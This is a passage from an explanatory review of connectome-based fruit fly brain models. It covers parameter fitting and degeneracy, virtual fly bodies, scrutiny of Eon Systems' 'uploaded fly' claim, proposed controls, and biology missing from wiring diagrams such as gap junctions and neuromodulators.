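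Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* that none of the 50 models gets every motion-detecting cell type right. In the model with the lowest error on test clips, T4d responds to dark edges instead of bright ones and is only weakly selective for direction. The team, which includes Lappalainen, corrected this by copying 12 parameters from the second-best model: T4d's time constant, its resting voltage and the strengths of its ten kinds of input. All eight subtypes of T4 and T5 then behaved correctly. However, the team knew what to correct only because physiologists had already recorded from these cells.

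A better score on the task isn't a reliable guide to the right model either. Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower task error better predicted the direction selectivity of T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60. But Dhawan reports that Karaneen and colleagues retrained such models in 2026 and found that models with similar task performance don't reliably have cells that match experiments. The models also aren't especially good at the task. In Dhawan's tests, the ten best had an average error only about 6% lower than that of a program that always outputs "no motion". A conventional image-processing network with the same number of parameters, counting the decoder's, did slightly better than the ten models.

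The models also differ in which cells they use to estimate motion. When Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5, 40 of the 50 models could still estimate motion in at most two of eight test clips. The other ten could do so in more clips, so some of their motion signals must travel through other cells. Predictions from any of those ten about the effect of silencing T4 and T5 in a fly could be badly wrong.

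Fitted parameters also depend on the exact wiring used to fit them. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) replaced the wiring of the 50 models with a mirrored version and left their parameters unchanged. The better a model had learned the task, the more its performance fell, with a rank correlation of 0.74. When the study retrained five models for 20,000 rounds, the gap shrank, but the ranking of the wirings depended on when training stopped. A rewired control is therefore a fair comparison for a fitted model only if the control is fully fitted too. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* found that differences in how a map of the compass circuit was reconstructed were enough to break trained networks. So the fitted values probably don't reflect only the properties of fly neurons. Some may compensate for errors in the map and would then be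 wrong for a corrected map.

### Degeneracy

Very different parameter values can produce the same activity, a property called degeneracy. The classic demonstration is *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), in which Prinz, Bucher and Marder used a three-cell model of one rhythm of the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Versions with widely different parameters produced nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

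In a small example, neuron C receives ten synapses from A, which excites it, and ten from B, which inhibits it. The connectome gives these counts but not the strengths. In one fit, every synapse has a strength of 0.1, so C's response is A − B, where A and B are the two neurons' firing rates. In another, A's synapses have a strength of 0.2 and B's 0.3, so the response is 2A − 3B. In the animal, the same odour drives both neurons, and B always fires half as fast as A, so both fits give the same response, A/2.

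| Condition | A | B | C in the first fit | C in the second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak odour | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong odour | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong odour, neuromodulator halves B's firing | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Strong odour, B silenced | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Both fits match every recording made with the odour alone, at any strength. Recording all three neurons this way for a year wouldn't distinguish the two fits, but silencing B once would. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* likewise notes that passive recordings of real brains are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and that researchers also need data from targeted perturbations.

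A fly model fitted in one internal state could reproduce that state perfectly and still respond wrongly when a modeller adds a neuromodulator such as dopamine. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) note in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* that neurons with different parameters but the same normal behaviour respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. They simulated 200 networks of stomatogastric-type neurons, arranged to control a four-legged gait, in which ion channel densities varied up to fivefold. The networks switched reliably from gallop to trot when a controller adjusted each neuron according to its own state, but applying the same fixed adjustments to every neuron is not reliable in such networks.

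Degeneracy also makes one part of the problem easier. Crabs with different parameters can all digest their food, which suggests that a generic fly emulation doesn't need the exact values of any particular fly. It can use any set that works in every condition it has to cover.

### What recordings from a few neurons add

Even a perfectly known wiring diagram may not determine the activity of the neurons in it. Suppose two neurons excite each other, each with a connection of strength 0.5, and both multiply their input by the same gain. If the gain is 1, a signal that travels once round the loop returns at a quarter of its size and soon dies out. If the gain is 3, it returns 2.25 times as large, and the activity grows until something else limits it. The wiring is the same in both cases, but a recording from either neuron would show which gain is closer to the real one.

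In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used pairs of simulated networks to work out how far this idea extends. In each pair, the "teacher" stands for the brain, and the "student" has the teacher's wiring but not its single-neuron parameters, such as each neuron's gain and bias (a constant input). They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

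A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly how many independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons are doing. The fly's compass is a simple case, because a single angle describes most of what its hundreds of neurons are doing. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. The theory also identifies which neurons are most worth recording.

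Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied the method to two networks with real fly wiring, the larva's motor circuit and the adult's head-direction system, which contains the compass. In both cases the teacher was still a simulation. The student also had advantages that no fly modeller has: its connections matched the teacher's exactly, its only unknowns were properties of single neurons, and it included every kind of biology in the teacher. The result is good evidence that a wiring diagram makes recordings far more informative, but it doesn't establish how many neurons someone would have to record in a living fly.

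A fitting program can also mistake an unrecorded neuron's influence for a connection between two recorded neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes avoiding this by stimulating neurons at random with light and using the connectome as a first guess at their effects on each other. Because the experimenter chooses the stimulation, unrecorded neurons can't have caused it, so the estimated effects remain correct on average as data accumulate.

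### What ApproxBrain certifies

If a model's output hardly depends on most of its neurons, fitting the model to that output reveals little about them. *ApproxBrain* measures how much of a connectome-based model one can remove before its behaviour changes. The method deletes whole neurons and leaves the equations of the others alone, so it doesn't test whether simpler neuron models would be enough. It then measures how far one chosen score falls, using random parameter values that weren't used to choose which neurons to delete. *ApproxBrain* describes some of the reduced models as "certified", which means only that the average fall in this score stayed within a set tolerance and that outright failures were rare.

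The reduced walking circuit with three interneurons passed this test. It kept its rhythm in all 32 new sets of parameters, and its score fell by 0.017 on average and by 0.33 at worst. In every set, removing any one of the three interneurons, or replacing it with its counterpart of the same type, made the circuit fail the criterion. But unlike the full model, the reduced circuit reportedly doesn't oscillate faster when the stimulation is stronger, so passing a test for rhythm doesn't show that a circuit reproduces changes in the rhythm's speed. Which neurons matter also depends on the score. The smallest networks found for two scores, the number of motor neurons that oscillated and the average strength of their oscillation, had only 3 of 11 non-motor neurons in common, excluding the stimulated one.

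A larger test used a simple model of the male fly's whole nervous system, stimulating the sensory neurons and taking the motor neurons as output. The search deleted 62,844 of 176,422 neurons, and the match with the original motor response fell by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the same number at random lowered the match by 0.73 on average. The smallest network with a certificate keeps the sensory and motor neurons and only 93 others, but its certificate allows the match to fall by as much as 0.5.

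The motor response in this test therefore carries little information about the parameters of the deleted neurons. To fit those parameters, modellers would need other behaviours, or recordings from the neurons themselves. The test does not show that a fly could do without these 62,844 neurons, because the model had one kind of input and one score, and nobody had fitted it to a fly.

### From the optic lobe to the rest of the brain

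The visual model benefits from conditions that are rare elsewhere in the fly, most importantly repetition. The same circuit recurs in hundreds of columns, so one synapse strength covers about 2,500 connections. Many cell types in the central brain have only one neuron on each side, so sharing their parameters between the two sides at best halves the number to fit.

Motion vision also has a well-defined task, with videos and correct answers already available. Nobody has an equivalent for the circuits that control whether a fly courts, feeds or sleeps. Even for vision, the task used to train the models may differ from the one the fly's brain performs. Real flies turn when they see certain stationary patterns of light and dark, as if the patterns were moving. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would show the same illusory motion in both orientations of the pattern. Only three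 did in one orientation, and a different three in the other. Training on true motion may have removed the illusion, though Dhawan's experiments don't establish the cause.

The circuit is also easier to model than most. Many of its neurons are small enough to treat as a single point. Signals flow mostly in one direction between near neighbours, so errors in a few parameters tend to have limited effects. In circuits with strong loops, a modest error can make activity die out or never stop, which is what went wrong with the smell code in the untrained brain-and-cord model. When the visual models disagreed, decades of recordings from T4, T5 and their inputs showed which were right. Most cell types elsewhere lack such recordings.

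Fly neurons connect to very few of their possible partners, and this favourable condition does carry over. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how the density of connections affects fitting, using artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain and fitted a copy that had the same connections but not their strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. If the copy also received noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. In the fly's brain, far fewer than 10% of the possible connections exist, and synapse counts provide rough estimates of their relative strengths. However, signals in the test networks flowed in one direction only, and the copies were trained on exactly the same task as the originals.

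Fitting to a task will therefore probably work next in regions that resemble the optic lobe, such as other sensory circuits with many repeated cells and a clear function. The compass is also promising because its activity is so simple that a few recordings could determine most of it. In most of the central brain and the nerve cord, the wiring and a plausible task are unlikely to be enough, so modellers will need recordings from many cell types, preferably made while an experimenter switches neurons on and off.

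## What a walking virtual fly does and does not prove

Apart from Minnick and colleagues' odour-seeking fly, the models described so far have no body, so researchers judge them by which neurons fire. If a model has a body, they can judge it by what the simulated fly does. This is often a weaker test, though it looks more direct, because the software that moves the body can produce most of the behaviour.

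### Why a brain model needs a body

A fly's movements determine much of what it senses next. When it turns left, the scene slides to the right across its eyes, one antenna moves closer to the source of a smell, and sensors in its legs register new joint angles. If a simulated brain has no body, the modeller has to invent this input by guessing what the senses would have registered after the model's own actions.

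The body also determines what a motor command does. The same muscle contraction swings a leg that is in the air but pushes the fly along if the foot is gripping the ground. *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a model of the brain, the body or the surroundings alone will always be incomplete.

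NeuroMechFly v2, a virtual fly body, runs in MuJoCo, a physics program that calculates forces, contacts and joint movements in small time steps. A camera at each eye produces an image of 721 points, about one for each facet of a real eye. Sensors on the antennae and mouthparts measure smells. An added force holds each foot to the surface and switches off when that leg lifts. This force lets the fly climb surfaces tilted past vertical, whereas without it the fly slips on a 30-degree slope.

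NeuroMechFly v2 also includes a walking controller. Six coupled oscillators, one for each leg, time the steps, and the shape of each step comes from recordings of real flies. A few rules free a leg that gets stuck. A user steers with only two numbers, one for each side of the body. Each number sets the speed and size of the steps on its side.

Those two numbers are enough to produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Wang-Chen and colleagues steered the fly with two controllers that contained no model neurons. The first multiplied the strength of each smell on each side of the head by a fixed weight, positive for an attractive smell and negative for an unpleasant one, and steered by the difference between the sides. The fly walked to the attractive source and avoided two unpleasant ones. The second used an equally simple rule to make the fly follow a moving ball.

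*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a second virtual body, built from microscope images of a dissected female. It has 67 rigid segments and 102 degrees of freedom, and it can fly as well as walk because the simulation approximates the forces of air on the wings. On a single processor core, computing the physics for 10 milliseconds of movement took 23 milliseconds for walking and 56 for flight.

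An ordinary artificial neural network moves this body. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many variations and strengthens whatever earns more reward. They rewarded the network for matching about 64 minutes of walking by real flies. At each moment, it receives signals from the body's sensors and a steering command that specifies how the body should move and turn next. It then sends 59 commands, mostly to joints. On paths it had not seen in training, the virtual fly kept an average of 3.9 feet on the ground at 1 centimetre per second and 3.1 at 4 centimetres per second, closely matching real flies. The network contains none of a fly's wiring, so lifelike walking alone isn't evidence that a model has a fly's brain.

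Neither body has realistic muscles throughout. Vaxenburg and colleagues use idealised motors at the joints, and they warn against treating the signals sent to these motors as biologically meaningful. To add muscles, researchers would have to locate every muscle and its attachment points, model how it pulls on the joint, and measure how it responds to nerve signals. Until they do, a spike in a model motor neuron cannot move a leg the way it would in a fly. Researchers must instead choose or train a translation from neural activity to movement, and this translation is the main source of doubt about virtual flies.

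### The fly that Eon Systems announced

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food drawn as banana slices, stops to clean off dust, then walks on and eats. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove these behaviours, according to Futurism. On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

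The 91% almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues' tests of their brain model without a body, so it doesn't measure how the fly in the video behaves. Andregg himself acknowledged that the FlyWire map does not include the body's motor neurons and that the model can't form long-term memories.

Two days later, Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the fly as combining existing parts: Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' vision model and the NeuroMechFly body. Shiu himself worked on the project.

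The program converts events in the virtual world into activity in chosen sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few output neurons, moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and repeats the cycle with the new sensory input. Eon Systems notes that this interval may be too long for some behaviours. A fly taking 15 steps a second spends 67 milliseconds on each, so the brain model could adjust each step about four times. Flight would be harder because a fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so three beats would pass between adjustments.

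The engineers chose by hand which neurons each event would stimulate and how strongly. They also chose how much each output neuron would affect the movement.

| What the fly does | Input to the brain model | Output neurons read | What shapes the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks forward | Taste | oDN1 | A walking controller trained to imitate flies |
| Turns towards food | Taste | DNa01 and DNa02 | The same walking controller |
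| Cleans its antennae | "Virtual dust" on the antennal touch neurons | aDN1 | A controller for grooming |
| Eats | Sugar on the legs or proboscis | MN9, a motor neuron | The body's feeding movement |

Vision has little influence on what the virtual fly does. The vision model calculates how the fly's visual neurons would respond, and the program copies their activity into the matching neurons of the brain model. Eon Systems calls this activity somewhat "decorative". Neurons that detect approaching objects do excite escape neurons in the brain model, but the company had not yet given the body an escape response.

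The brain model influences when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, while other software determines how its legs move. Eon Systems compare the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, because someone who knows their positions can predict the car's path without simulating the engine. That is a fair defence of the design. But the other software would make the legs move smoothly even if the brain model were wrong, so the video's only evidence about the brain model is when and where the fly does each of these things.

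Even that evidence is thin here. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on how to validate brain emulations, points out in its critique *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the arena may offer only one correct action at a time. The fly grooms when there is dust and eats when there is food, so it may never have to choose. The Foundation also argues that a body programmed to balance and step can turn badly timed or even random signals into what looks like behaviour.

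This criticism applies more strongly to the walking than to the route. With random commands, the fly would still walk convincingly, but it would probably seldom find the banana. If the connectome's path from taste neurons to steering neurons guides the fly to food, that is a modest but interesting result, and a control with a rewired connectome could test it. Eon Systems reported no such control in its account. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released the brain model's code, which was already public, but not the new code connecting it to the body.

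Eon Systems itself lists most of the limits that critics raised. The neurons are simplified, and hunger, mating state, hormones and learning are largely missing. The simulation reads out only a handful of neurons to stand in for more than a thousand descending neurons, which often work in groups, and it has no nerve cord. Eon writes that the results "should not yet be interpreted as a proof that structure alone is sufficient". It describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, which is hard to reconcile with the claim two days earlier of "a real uploaded animal".

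### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington made a virtual fly walk using the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. *The digital sphinx* (2026), their preprint, connects the worm network to a simulated fly body and keeps the network's parameters fixed. A separate artificial network, trained by deep reinforcement learning, carries signals from the fly's body into the worm's neurons and converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. After training, the fly walked much as a real one does.

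A simple example shows why this can work. In a common insect gait, three legs swing forward while the other three push, and then they swap. Suppose a single neuron in the network rises and falls rhythmically. An interface that multiplies its activity by +1 for three legs and by −1 for the other three already produces the alternation. With a second neuron that runs a quarter of a cycle ahead, the interface can give each leg any timing φ it likes:

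> sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ × sin ωt + sin φ × cos ωt

Here ω sets the speed of the rhythm, and sin ωt and cos ωt are the activities of the two neurons. The interface needs only two weights per leg, cos φ and sin φ. The network supplies the rhythm, while the twelve weights determine when each leg moves, so everything specific to a fly is in the interface. Even a network without a rhythm might be enough, because the legs' positions pass through it and a trained interface could compute the next movement from them.

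Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's. They hadn't tested this, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to replace the worm network with a random one, a shuffled one or some other simple system. Two reviewers also questioned whether the result is as meaningless as it looks. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a real rhythm that the interface used. The same approach might fail for behaviour that needs more than rhythm, such as navigating by sight.

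These objections limit how far the result extends, but walking is still a poor test of whether the wiring is correct. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose that, after training, a virtual fly walks in 95 of 100 attempts with the correct wiring and in 90 of 100 with the wrong wiring. Seeing it walk then multiplies the odds in favour of the correct wiring by 95/90, or about 1.06. This number gets closer to 1 as the trained interface becomes more powerful.

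Srinivas Turaga, who helped build Vaxenburg's virtual body and the vision model, made a similar point about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who like Turaga had no part in the preprint, said the work suggests a control other researchers should run, which is to test whether a randomly connected network would do the same. He thought even 300 neurons contain enough varied activity for deep learning to turn into plausible leg movements.

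Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Eon Systems had disclosed too little for anyone to reproduce their system, so Brunton's team chose their own task and design for the sphinx. The sphinx's interface learned to use whatever activity the worm's neurons produced, while Eon say they set the links between neurons and movement by hand and used trained controllers only downstream of those links. The sphinx is therefore strong evidence that a walking body doesn't imply a working brain, but weaker evidence about why Eon's fly reached its food.

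### Connectomes inside trained controllers

Even if training can make almost any network walk, the real wiring might make walking easier to learn or more accurate. Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026, first released in February), using the FlyWire map as the architecture of a controller for Vaxenburg's virtual fly body.

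The controller's neurons are not much like real ones. Each holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At every update, it adds up the numbers of the neurons connected to it, weighted by synapse counts, and a small trained network shared by all the neurons calculates its new state. Each neuron also has its own trained values, which represent properties such as excitability. Another trained network feeds the body's 1,253 sensory values into the sensory neurons. A third, which takes the place of the missing nerve cord, turns the state of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

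Jin and colleagues first trained the controller to imitate Vaxenburg's walking network, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They trained three other networks the same way: a rewired copy that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, a fully random network, and a conventional network with more parameters. The table gives the average error in the body's direction, in degrees.

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
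|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired copy | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Conventional network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The connectome had the smallest error in every condition and learned faster. But the rewired copy came within about 5 degrees of it even in the sharp turn, so a video of either one would look like a success. An experimenter has to compare them to see that the wiring made any difference.

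It's also doubtful that the connectome helps here for the reasons it helps a fly. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, although Shiu and colleagues' predictions got much worse when they did the same. A version with no synapse counts and no distinction between excitation and inhibition still beat all the controls, though losing that distinction would be disastrous in a real fly. The advantage probably comes from the network's broad layout, such as how many connections separate the senses from the outputs, rather than from the circuits flies use to walk.

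### Brains that evolve

Those routes from the senses to the outputs decided the result of another comparison, in which the connectome at first did worse. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, September 2026) simulated animals evolving in a flat square world with patches of food. The animals have no legs and can only move forward, turn and eat. Some populations started with a brain based on a compressed FlyWire map, with 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 Kenyon cells, and others started with rewired versions of that brain. Each population had 512 animals and evolved for 600 generations, in four settings that differed in whether a predator hunted the animals and whether some of the food was toxic.

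Park had chosen in advance to compare the populations mainly by their average performance over the whole run, and on that measure they did about equally well. By the end, however, those with two standard kinds of rewiring were ahead by about 0.2 units of fitness, equivalent to about five bites of good food at 0.04 units each.

Park traced the result to shortcuts between the smell receptors and the descending neurons. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the receptors' output goes directly to descending neurons, and a signal typically crosses three synapses to reach them. Both kinds of rewiring raised the direct share to more than 10%, so most signals needed only one synapse. The shorter path helps in a world where a fly benefits from turning quickly towards a smell.

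Two further controls kept every connection leaving a sensory neuron or arriving at a descending neuron, and rewired only the rest. The rewired populations then no longer outperformed the connectome. The connectome differed from the first control by an average of +0.002 and from the second by −0.074. Both values fell within the ±0.10 range that Park counted as equivalent, although the second only just qualified. When Park added shortcuts to the connectome itself, its fitness rose by 0.44, with a gain in all ten repetitions. Moving the same kinds of connections without creating shortcuts had no such effect.

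Park's result is good evidence that the choice of control can reverse a study's conclusion, but only weak evidence that the fly's interior wiring is useless. The animals never evolved a detectable ability to learn which smells meant food, which is one function of the fly's smell circuits, and their bodies required little of the brain. The result also bears on Jin and colleagues' comparison. Their rewired copy preserved the number of connections but not the routes from the senses to the outputs, so those routes may account for some of the connectome's advantage.

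### Flies that play video games

The release of the male connectome on 3 September 2026 prompted many amateur demonstrations. By the following Monday, developers had connected it to the shooting game Doom and to Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In Alex Wormuth's Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a mapping converts neural activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal, according to Gizmodo. In Jessica Paquette's Super Mario 64 project, Mario jumped about and repeatedly ran into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* also describes versions for Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which players slash blocks in time to music.

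Mineault looked for the source code behind these projects and found that most do not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it was overtrained on one track, didn't work on others and made little use of what it saw, so it had in effect memorised a sequence. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or used gradient methods to adjust the connectome itself. In those, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He still welcomed the public interest and thought some real science might come out of it.

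Failures are equally hard to interpret. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, Downes (2026) comments on a developer's failed attempt to teach the male connectome Pong, a game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The model may have lacked the right learning rule or received its input through the wrong neurons, or, as Downes suggests, fly brains may be incapable of learning Pong. Testing the model on a task that real flies perform would at least rule out the last explanation.

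### Controls for a convincing demonstration

One of the eLife reviewers asked how Brunton's team could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't known it from the start, for instance if they had used a fly's connectome. A series of controls could answer that question for a scene like Eon's walk to the banana.

The easiest test is to replace the brain model's output with constant commands, random commands or commands recorded in an earlier run, while leaving the body and arena unchanged. If the virtual fly still finds the food, it didn't need the brain model to do so.

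The virtual fly should next be compared with several kinds of rewired brains. One kind should preserve each neuron's number of connections, and another should also preserve the connections at the sensory and output ends, as Park's did. If the demonstration involves training, every rewired copy needs the same amount of training and its own best settings. The result should be reported as a difference in success rates over many copies rather than a single video.

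Engineers should also limit the interface by fixing the links between neurons and movement before the test, using recordings of real flies, so that they can't tune the links until the scene works. Eon Systems suggest collecting such recordings to learn how a descending neuron's firing translates into behaviour. If the interface has to be trained, it should be small, and the fly should be tested on tasks that weren't used in training. The Beat Saber fly would have failed such a test if given a second song.

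A harder scene would make the virtual fly choose between competing actions. Dust could land on its antennae just as it reaches the food, or the food could taste both sweet and bitter. Experimenters would record what real flies do in the same situation, including how often they differ from one another, and compare the proportion making each choice with the virtual fly's results. Random switching between programmed actions could reproduce the original scene but would be unlikely to match these proportions.

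None of this tests whether the model produces behavior the way a real fly's brain does. To test that, experimenters can silence the DNa02 neuron on one side in both the model and living flies, and compare how much their turning changes. They can also check whether the model's compass neurons track the virtual fly's turns, which nobody trained the model to do. This check is useful because a virtual body that walks well can't produce the correct compass activity. The Carboncopies Foundation lists the compass among its criteria.

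The most demanding control is to remove the programmed walking. Minnick and colleagues still used NeuroMechFly's own controller for stepping, and Guan and colleagues' leg circuits had no body to move. If a virtual fly walked with its own nerve cord driving simulated muscles, and stumbled when the experimenter shuffled the cord's wiring, nobody could attribute its steps to an imitation of walking.

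## What the wiring diagram leaves out

A virtual fly could pass many of these controls even with a coarse brain model that has identical point neurons, fixed chemical synapses and no hunger. Sceptics expect such a model to get much of a fly's behaviour wrong, because it omits gap junctions, ion channels, receptor types, graded signals, separate computation in a neuron's branches, neuromodulators, internal states, changes in synapses, and glia. Some of these stay nearly constant while a fly behaves, so a modeller could measure them once and add them. Others change within hours or even seconds, so a model that holds them fixed will be right only some of the time.

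### Gap junctions

Steady flight depends on gap junctions, which present connectomes largely miss. On each side of a fruit fly's body, five motor neurons drive the muscle that pulls the wings down. For *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight* (2023), Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues recorded these neurons in tethered flies while tracking the wingbeat with a laser. Each neuron fired only once every 20 to 40 wingbeats. All five fired at the same rate, with their spikes staggered fairly evenly in time. After a spike, calcium in that neuron's part of the muscle rises within about 6 milliseconds and fades over about 80, so staggered spikes keep wing power steady.

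The team found no sign of chemical synapses among the five neurons. A map of chemical synapses would therefore show five unconnected cells with shared input, although weak gap junctions join them and stagger their spikes. When the team reduced the gap-junction protein, the spikes were no longer staggered and their timing became more random. When the team made the neurons produce extra protein, they tended to fire together, and the wingbeat frequency fluctuated eight times as much.

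Strengthening the gap junctions thus reversed their normal effect. In the team's computer model, the neurons took turns firing when a voltage change in one cell caused a change less than 5% as large in its neighbour. Above 21%, they fired in unison. The measured values were between 1% and 2.3%. A modeller therefore needs to know how strong the gap junctions are as well as where they are.

Gap junctions also connect motion-sensitive neurons on opposite sides of the brain. Pokusaeva, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *Bilateral interactions of optic-flow sensitive neurons coordinate course control in flies*, showed walking flies a pattern that moved on only one side. The flies turned strongly against front-to-back motion and weakly with back-to-front motion. When a scene rotates all around them, flies turn with it. Such a scene combines both motions, so adding the two one-sided responses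 would wrongly predict a turn against the rotation. The team concluded that the two sides interact, and that flies need the gap junctions between them for proper course control.

Gap junctions are hard to find in electron microscope images because staining varies and membranes often lie at an angle to the cut, as *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior* explains for the nematode. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a way to label a gap-junction protein and locate it with a light microscope. Insect gap junctions are made of different proteins from mammalian ones, so the fly would need its own labels.

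Adding a known gap junction to a model takes one extra term, proportional to the voltage difference between the two cells. But a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron doesn't produce realistically shaped spikes, and a spike's shape affects what passes through the junction. In the flight neurons, the dip in voltage after a spike crossed the junction about four times as effectively as the peak did.

### Ion channels and receptors

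Weak gap junctions stagger the flight neurons' spikes only because of how these neurons generate spikes, which depends on their ion channels. When Hürkey and colleagues nearly doubled the current through one potassium channel, Shab, without altering the gap junctions, the neurons became more likely to fire together. Reducing the current by about 70% had no detectable effect. The team did not measure the steadiness of the wingbeat in this experiment, but synchronous firing made it unsteady in the flies with extra gap-junction protein.

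A coarse model gives every neuron the same electrical constants, so it can't represent this change. Fixing this may not require much detail, since a model neuron with only three variables predicted the effect of extra Shab. Measuring the channels takes more work, because researchers have to record from each cell type with electrodes.

A transmitter's effect depends on the receiving neuron's receptors. Glutamate inhibits a fly neuron if it opens chloride channels but can excite it through other receptors. When Hürkey and colleagues reduced the receptors for GABA or the glutamate-gated chloride channels in the flight motor neurons, the neurons fired faster, which in normal flies goes with a faster wingbeat. The number of receptors therefore affects a connection's strength even when the number of synapses stays the same.

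Gene activity can show which receptors a cell type makes, and such data already determined which connections excite and which inhibit in the trained model of motion vision. Gene activity is a less reliable guide to how strong a connection is, because a cell can make a receptor without placing it equally at all its synapses. A modeller would have to measure the strength or fit it.

### Graded signals and separate branches

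Many visual neurons never spike. The HS cells, which detect horizontal motion, signal through graded changes in voltage. When Pokusaeva and colleagues silenced them and a related group of cells, flies turned less strongly with a rotating scene, and the two sides no longer interacted as before.

This shows that the cells matter to the behaviour, though it doesn't isolate the effect of graded signalling. The spiking model's threshold does suggest a problem. It is 7 mV above rest, so an input that raises a model neuron's voltage by 5 mV produces no output, whereas a graded neuron could pass on a signal at 1 mV and a stronger one at 5 mV. Modellers can correct this by letting output vary with voltage, as the motion-vision model does, but they need to know which neurons are graded, and a wiring diagram doesn't record that.

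A similar problem arises when branches of one neuron act separately. Suppose a neuron has two well-separated branches, each with its own output synapses. One receives an excitatory input of 10 and the other an inhibitory input of 10. A point neuron adds the two, gets zero and sends no signal. In the real cell, the first branch may signal to its partners while the second does not.

The branches of the visual neuron CT1 work roughly as separate electrical units, and the motion-vision model treats the cell as two neurons. Splitting a neuron in a model is easy once someone knows where to divide it. The connectome gives the neuron's shape, but electrical separation also depends on the membrane and its channels. Directly testing how this separation affects behaviour is hard, because an experimenter would have to make the branches act as one without changing anything else about the cell.

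### Neuromodulators, hunger and hormones

A neuron can release a neuromodulator away from any synapse. The chemical spreads through the surrounding fluid, or through the blood as a hormone, and acts on cells that have a receptor for it. Electron microscope images don't show which cells it reaches.

Eve Marder has studied neuromodulators in the stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of neurons that moves a crab's stomach. It produces two rhythms, and many of its neurons can switch from one to the other while the wiring stays the same. Some synapses have no effect until a modulator strengthens them. Marder argued in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that a connectome provides only "a minimal structure", from which modulators assemble the circuits that produce behaviour. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies nematodes, similarly wrote in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that each wiring map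 encodes several circuits, "some of which are active and some of which are latent". The wiring limits what an animal can do, but it doesn't determine which of the possible circuits is active at a given moment.

A starved fly searches for the source of a faint vinegar smell, while a fed fly does not. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* traces part of the difference to the neurons that detect smells. These neurons make a receptor for a neuropeptide called sNPF, and after a meal, insulin-like hormones limit how much they make. When the hormone level falls, the neurons make more of the receptor and respond more strongly to vinegar. Removing either sNPF or its receptor from these neurons made hungry flies search less, and adding more of the receptor made fed flies search too.

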